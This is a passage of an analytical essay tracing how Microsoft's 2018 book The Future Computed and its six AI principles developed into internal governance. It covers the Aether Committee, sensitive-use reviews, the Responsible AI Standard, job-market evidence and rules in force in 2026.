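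Microsoft's worry about innovation has some merit, because strict liability raises the price of useful products and small firms may struggle to insure themselves. But strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that the rest of the industry ignores. For products that can injure people, the European choice seems better, especially when the victim cannot find out how careful the developer was.

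### The forecast and the law in 2026

Smith and Shum's forecast, which runs until January 2038, was so broad that it could hardly fail. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, six and a half years after the book. Many of its main duties, those for high-risk systems such as ones that screen job applicants, still do not apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The United States has moved more slowly. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), described three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, and none was law in early December.

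Europe's delay lends some support to the book's third step, since it happened partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. But the Act also gave the standards bodies a deadline and a reason to start, and voluntary practice might have taken even longer.

### Jobs

The third chapter is about work, and its main example is the cash machine. As cash machines spread, the average number of tellers in an American bank branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total employment rose. Tellers moved from counting cash to selling and helping customers.

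This can happen, but only if demand grows enough. A bank that cuts its tellers from 20 to 13 per branch needs 54 percent more branches to employ the same number of tellers, and Microsoft does not say how many branches opened. The example also stops in 2004, before customers could do most of their banking by phone. A bank may open more branches if a machine makes them cheaper to run, but not if an app replaces them. Five pages later, the book itself predicts that banks will need "network engineers instead of tellers".

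The Future Computed says that new technologies have more often created jobs than destroyed them, and it is hopeful about AI. As evidence that AI will create jobs, it cites a forecast by the research firm Forrester that AI would displace 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and create 14.9 million. The book doesn't mention that this is a net loss of 9.8 million. The foreword is more careful, and says that "no one has a crystal ball". It describes how cars replaced horses, which had consumed about a quarter of farmers' output, and how farmers then grew too much of other crops, which helped bring on an agricultural depression.

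Two studies from 2025 give a better idea of the early effects. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but not among older workers in the same occupations. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. The American study suggests that the first losses fall on people who have not yet started a career. Neither study covers the more capable systems of 2026, so they cannot settle whether Forrester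 was right.

The book says people should keep learning throughout their lives and every student should have the chance to study computer science, which only 4,810 of 37,000 American high schools offered at an advanced level. This advice now looks awkward, because young software developers were among those whose employment fell most in the American study. The book's recommendations for apprenticeships, more teaching of the humanities, and hiring based on proven skills instead of degrees have lasted better. Many of its examples involve LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

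The chapter is most concrete about gig work, in which people find individual tasks through online platforms. Most laws recognise only employees and independent contractors, and platforms usually treat their workers as contractors, who get no minimum wage or protection from discrimination. Microsoft suggests exploring a category between the two, wider rights to collective bargaining, and voluntary industry standards. It also describes its own policy, which sets minimum pay for this work and requires payment within a week. Microsoft acknowledges in an endnote that online platforms accounted for less than 1 percent of the workforce by most estimates, so the chapter gives them a lot of space for their size.

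Benefits such as health insurance and pensions affect far more people, since many workers in the United States lose them when they change jobs. Microsoft wants benefits to move with the worker and gives three models. Employers in an industry can pay into a common fund, as construction firms already do. A platform can collect a contribution with each payment, as Care.com does for carers. Or governments can require and fund the benefits themselves. The first two models help people who move between jobs, but not those who cannot find one. The book proposes reforming unemployment insurance for that group, and it mentions, without endorsing it, the idea of funding the safety net with taxes on something other than wages. If Forrester's forecast is even roughly right, that idea deserved more than a paragraph, because a safety net funded by taxes on wages would lose revenue as more people came to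 need it.

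## How the principles became company rules

When the book came out in January 2018, Microsoft had no fairness test that an AI system had to pass before release. Axios asked Shum how fair the algorithms were that already helped decide on loans, jobs and parole, and he said there was bias in the data, the models and the training. He said Microsoft would ideally have "shipping criteria" and hold back any system that failed them, as it did with accessibility, "but we're not there yet".

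Fourteen months later, Microsoft had still not added an ethics review to its pre-release audits. On 25 March 2019 Shum told a conference in San Francisco that the company would do so "one day very soon", as Boyle reported in *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist*. Microsoft already had reviews for privacy, security and accessibility.

Microsoft introduced its first written internal rules for AI that autumn, around the time Shum stopped leading the AI and Research group. It has since rewritten them twice and added several kinds of review. These rules and reviews go well beyond the book, but they are still not quite the test that Shum described.

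### The Aether Committee

The oldest part of the system is the Aether Committee, whose members are Microsoft employees from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. They advise senior leaders on problems that arise in developing and selling AI, and they guide product teams. According to Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI*, the committee had working groups on sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explanations of AI decisions, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. The groups also produced software, such as Fairlearn, which lets developers compare how well a system works for different groups of people.

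Accounts conflict over who founded the committee. In an email of March 2018, Nadella credited Shum and Smith. The page *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website credits Horvitz and Smith, dates the founding to 2016, and does not mention Shum. Horvitz chaired the committee and worked in Shum's group, so Nadella may have named Shum because he was the executive in charge. Horvitz was closer to the work, but he has an interest in being credited for it.

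Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the Aether committee in 2020, partly through interviews with Horvitz and other leaders. Employees could raise a concern through a line called Ask AETHER, and the committee then wrote a report for senior management, according to Wright (2020), in *Research summary*. A working group passed difficult cases to the full committee, which sent them to the Senior Leadership Team, often with several options and their trade-offs. That team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases, according to Microsoft's training material. Its members were also responsible for the company's sales.

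The committee also examines new technology before release. Its members studied early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and advised the product teams months before either became generally available.

### Sensitive-use review

In 2017, before the book appeared, an Aether working group proposed criteria for deciding which AI projects needed special review. They have barely changed since. A project is a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

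- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status or access to credit, work or housing
- restricting someone's human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly.

Because the criteria cover misuse, a team cannot avoid review by citing good intentions. The pneumonia system would meet the first criterion and the loan score would meet the second, no matter how accurate they were.

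Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one request through a three-stage review. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

In the first stage, identification, an employee saw that the request might be sensitive and submitted all three uses through a central tool. Such submissions go to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who links colleagues with the central office.

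In the second stage, assessment, the champ gathers facts and looks for earlier decisions on similar cases. Here the champ worked with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer, and they sent all three uses to Aether's working group.

The third stage is mitigation, in which the group recommends how to reduce the risks or advises against the project. The group would not support the traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the safeguards were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. It allowed a trial inside the prison, provided that the agency kept people in control of the system, trained its staff, and checked with Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

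The three cases involved the same customer and technology and differed only in setting. A false match at the roadside could lead police to arrest a stranger, whereas prison staff already know who should be in the building. The six principles alone would not have distinguished these cases, because a system can be equally fair, secure and well documented in both places.

In April 2019, Smith described what was probably the same refusal, saying that Microsoft had turned down a California agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. His reason, according to Claims Journal (2019), was that the system had been trained on mostly white and male pictures, so police would wrongly hold more women and members of minorities for questioning. A more accurate system would remove that objection, but police would still be scanning the face of everyone they stopped. Microsoft's working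 group also left open the possibility of approving the idea later by calling it "premature".

### The Office of Responsible AI and its Standard

In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, now leads. It took over the sensitive-use reviews, while Aether kept its advisory role. The office also writes the company's rules, helps teams and customers follow them, and works on public policy. Microsoft (2021) said it had borrowed the structure of a central hub with representatives across the company from its work on privacy, security and accessibility, the same three areas Shum had named. The policy role is awkward because the office is responsible for restraining Microsoft's products and also helps shape the laws that will restrain them.

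The office's main product is the Responsible AI Standard. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote the second version, which Microsoft published in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). It has 17 goals, each under one of the six principles. Most goals have a list of numbered requirements, many of which have recommended tools.

Fairness has three goals. The first, on quality of service, shows how a principle becomes something that a reviewer can check. Applied to the face classifier from *Gender Shades*, it works like this:

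| Level | What Microsoft wrote | What it would mean for the face classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should treat all people fairly | Unclear |
| Goal | Similar quality of service for identified groups | Similar error rates for women and men of every skin type |
| Requirements | Identify groups at risk, including combinations; set a largest acceptable gap; test against it | Treat darker-skinned women as a group; choose a limit, say two percentage points; measure the gap |
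| Evidence | Impact assessment, test results, information for customers | Error rates for each group and a public note of any gap that remains |

A team that followed these steps in 2017 would have found the gap of 20.8 percentage points before Buolamwini and Gebru did. The phrase "groups defined by a combination of factors" is particularly useful because separate figures for women and for dark-skinned people would not have shown how badly the classifier performed on dark-skinned women.

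The second goal covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities, such as loans, jobs and housing. For these systems, Microsoft chooses a measure of fairness, which the book did not do. Teams must try to minimise the difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. In the earlier loan example, the bank lends to 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B. This is acceptable under the book's definition, but under the Standard the 30-point difference is a problem to reduce or explain.

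To close the gap entirely, the bank would have to lend to 30 of group A's high-risk applicants, about 21 of whom would default. Microsoft lets a team document "justifiable factors" instead of closing the gap, and the bank would presumably cite the groups' different default rates. Microsoft also admits that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs" and tells teams to consult their lawyers.

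The third goal, on stereotyping and demeaning content, covers cases like the image search for "CEO". Teams must test for such content and try to reduce it, but Microsoft sets no numerical limit and concedes that methods for fixing the problem are less advanced.

None of the three fairness goals quite provides Shum's shipping criteria. Each team chooses its own limits. If its system doesn't meet them, the team must reconsider the design, record the reasons for the gap, and tell customers about it. Reviewers may still object, but the fairness goals don't prohibit the system from shipping. There is a case for this flexibility, since a speech recogniser that works unevenly may still help everyone who uses it. But a warning to customers does little for people who never chose the product, such as a loan applicant whose bank bought it.

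Of the other principles, reliability and transparency have detailed requirements, while privacy, security and inclusiveness each have one sentence requiring teams to follow the company's existing standards. For inclusiveness, those are the accessibility standards. The book's broader ambition to "empower everyone" did not become a separate requirement.

### Three products that changed

Crampton introduced the second version in a Microsoft post that gives three examples of what the company had learned. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its own tests had not covered enough of the ways people speak. It hired a sociolinguist, who studies how language varies between communities, and set out to collect more recordings,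 which raised the question of how to do so respectfully. As with the face classifier, outsiders measured the errors by group and Microsoft then improved its data. The fairness requirements are meant to make the company's own teams measure such errors first.

The second example is Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real person's. Impostors could use it to deceive people. After a sensitive-use review, Microsoft limited which customers could use it, defined the acceptable uses, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker took part in making the voice.

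The third example is Azure Face, the cloud service that analyses faces for other companies' software. On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the functions that inferred a person's emotions, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. It had repaired its gender classifier four years earlier. The functions became unavailable to new customers that week, according to Popular Science's *Why Microsoft is rolling back its AI-powered facial analysis tech*, and existing customers had longer to stop using them.

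The objection to inferring emotions went beyond unequal error rates. According to Fortune, Sarah Bird, a product manager at Microsoft, said that there was no agreed definition of emotions and that the link between expressions and feelings could not be generalised across regions, groups and situations. More data would not solve these problems. The relevant goal in the Standard is "fit for purpose", which requires a team to document how well a system's output represents what it is supposed to measure. Microsoft lists this goal under accountability, but it concerns whether the product works at all, which is a more basic question than who is responsible for it.

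The withdrawal covered only one service. Microsoft kept the functions in Seeing AI and promised only careful analysis of other systems that claim to read emotions. It also kept selling face recognition, which identifies people. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced a Limited Access policy under which only approved customers could use face recognition, and only for approved purposes.

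### Objections

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had doubted that such principles could work before Microsoft published any of these rules. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared them with medical ethics, which rests on similarly broad principles. Medicine also has four things that AI development lacks:

- common aims, and a duty to act in the patient's interest
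- a long professional history with settled norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability.

Without these, he argued, agreement on principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague but argues that a company's auditors can still use them, treating each declared principle as an objective and investigating before release how a system might fail to meet it.

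The Standard is good evidence for that reply. It gives Microsoft a method, which addresses Mittelstadt's third point, and it may in time create professional norms. It does much less to address his first and fourth points. A doctor who neglects a patient can lose the right to practise, whereas a product team that ignores the Standard answers only to Microsoft. The principles are now specific enough to guide people inside the company, but outsiders cannot enforce them.

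Even the guidance was doubtful in the case of the Pentagon's cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion, which Microsoft won in 2019. According to Wright's account of the Berkeley study, Microsoft held that its principles did not rule out military work if the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. Aether published no objection, although it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reported from the same study that Aether had helped write the company's internal policy on defence contracts.

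Aether may therefore have influenced the terms but not the decision to bid. Its advice was private, so outsiders cannot tell. Microsoft was right, however, about the text of the six principles. They concern how a system behaves and who is accountable for it, so they gave employees who opposed military work little to cite. Nadella's dropped rule that AI must assist humanity would at least have given those employees a starting point for their argument.

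The most damaging evidence is that Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the principles to products. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. In a recording from that October, vice president John Montgomery told the team that pressure from Nadella and Scott to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high".

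Montgomery also said the work would move into the product teams. Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, and the Office of Responsible AI remained in place. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, was not reassured. Moving ethics work into product teams can be sensible because those teams make the decisions, but they also have deadlines to meet, and a central team has less to lose by objecting.

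Before Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, its ethics team warned that users could imitate an artist's work almost perfectly by typing the artist's name. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft did not do this before releasing the tool in its first test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns, and the two accounts could both be true. The principles did not settle whether to block the names, since none of them mentions artists' livelihoods.

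### The rules in 2026

Microsoft now reviews far more AI than it did then. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September, counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The sensitive-use team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so nearly a quarter came in that year. More than 30 percent of the year's cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy.

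These figures measure workload, not how many reviews ended in approval, changes or refusal. Microsoft has said it declined to build or deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023). An annual count of refusals and major changes would better show how strict the process is.

Microsoft still misses some problems. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, its AI assistant, to open files without leaving a record in the main audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The discovery again came from outside the company, but by then Microsoft had a procedure for receiving such reports.

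The report also describes a third version of the Standard, which separates the duties of developers from those of deployers. The book's accountability principle had left this division unclear. But the deployer rules cover Microsoft's own use of other companies' AI, so they would not bind the gym in the changing-room example. The developer rules include core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and further requirements for particular situations, such as agents.

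Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through a sensitive-use review because it can act for its user. The user must approve every action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions gave permission. The 2018 principles had no approval rule of this kind. The exception is a weak point, because someone who asks Cowork to write and send a summary may have approved the email before reading it.

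Microsoft calls the six principles the "north star" of its governance, but several of its current rules have other sources:

| Rule | Main source |
|---|---|
| Fairness goals | The 2018 principle, and research on testing by group |
| Sensitive-use review | Aether's criteria of 2017, including human rights |
| Privacy, security and accessibility rules | Separate company standards |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Risks to national security and public safety |
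| Sensitive Interactions Policy | Risks from social and emotional conversations with AI |
| Current summaries of training data | The transparency principle, with details from Californian and EU rules |

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025, covers its most advanced models. Microsoft uses it to track abilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Future Computed had raised the question of control eight years earlier but did not make it one of the six principles, and the most specific answer is in this separate policy.

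The Sensitive Interactions Policy departs more openly from the book, which had welcomed assistants with "emotional intelligence". Microsoft's teams must now use techniques that prevent AI from behaving as if it were human, and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The six principles did not require this change, but the risk of entanglement became hard to ignore once millions of people had started to confide in chatbots.

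Microsoft also limits what its customers may do. In May 2024 it changed the terms of Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, to bar face recognition by or for police departments in the United States. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The second limit resembles the refusal in California, but as a general rule. It applies to only one service, however, and Microsoft has told Canadian members of parliament that it does sell face recognition for law enforcement, subject to sensitive-use review, as openparliament.ca records. Microsoft can also easily loosen such terms. An earlier version of the Azure OpenAI terms had prohibited all users, not only police, from identifying people by their faces.
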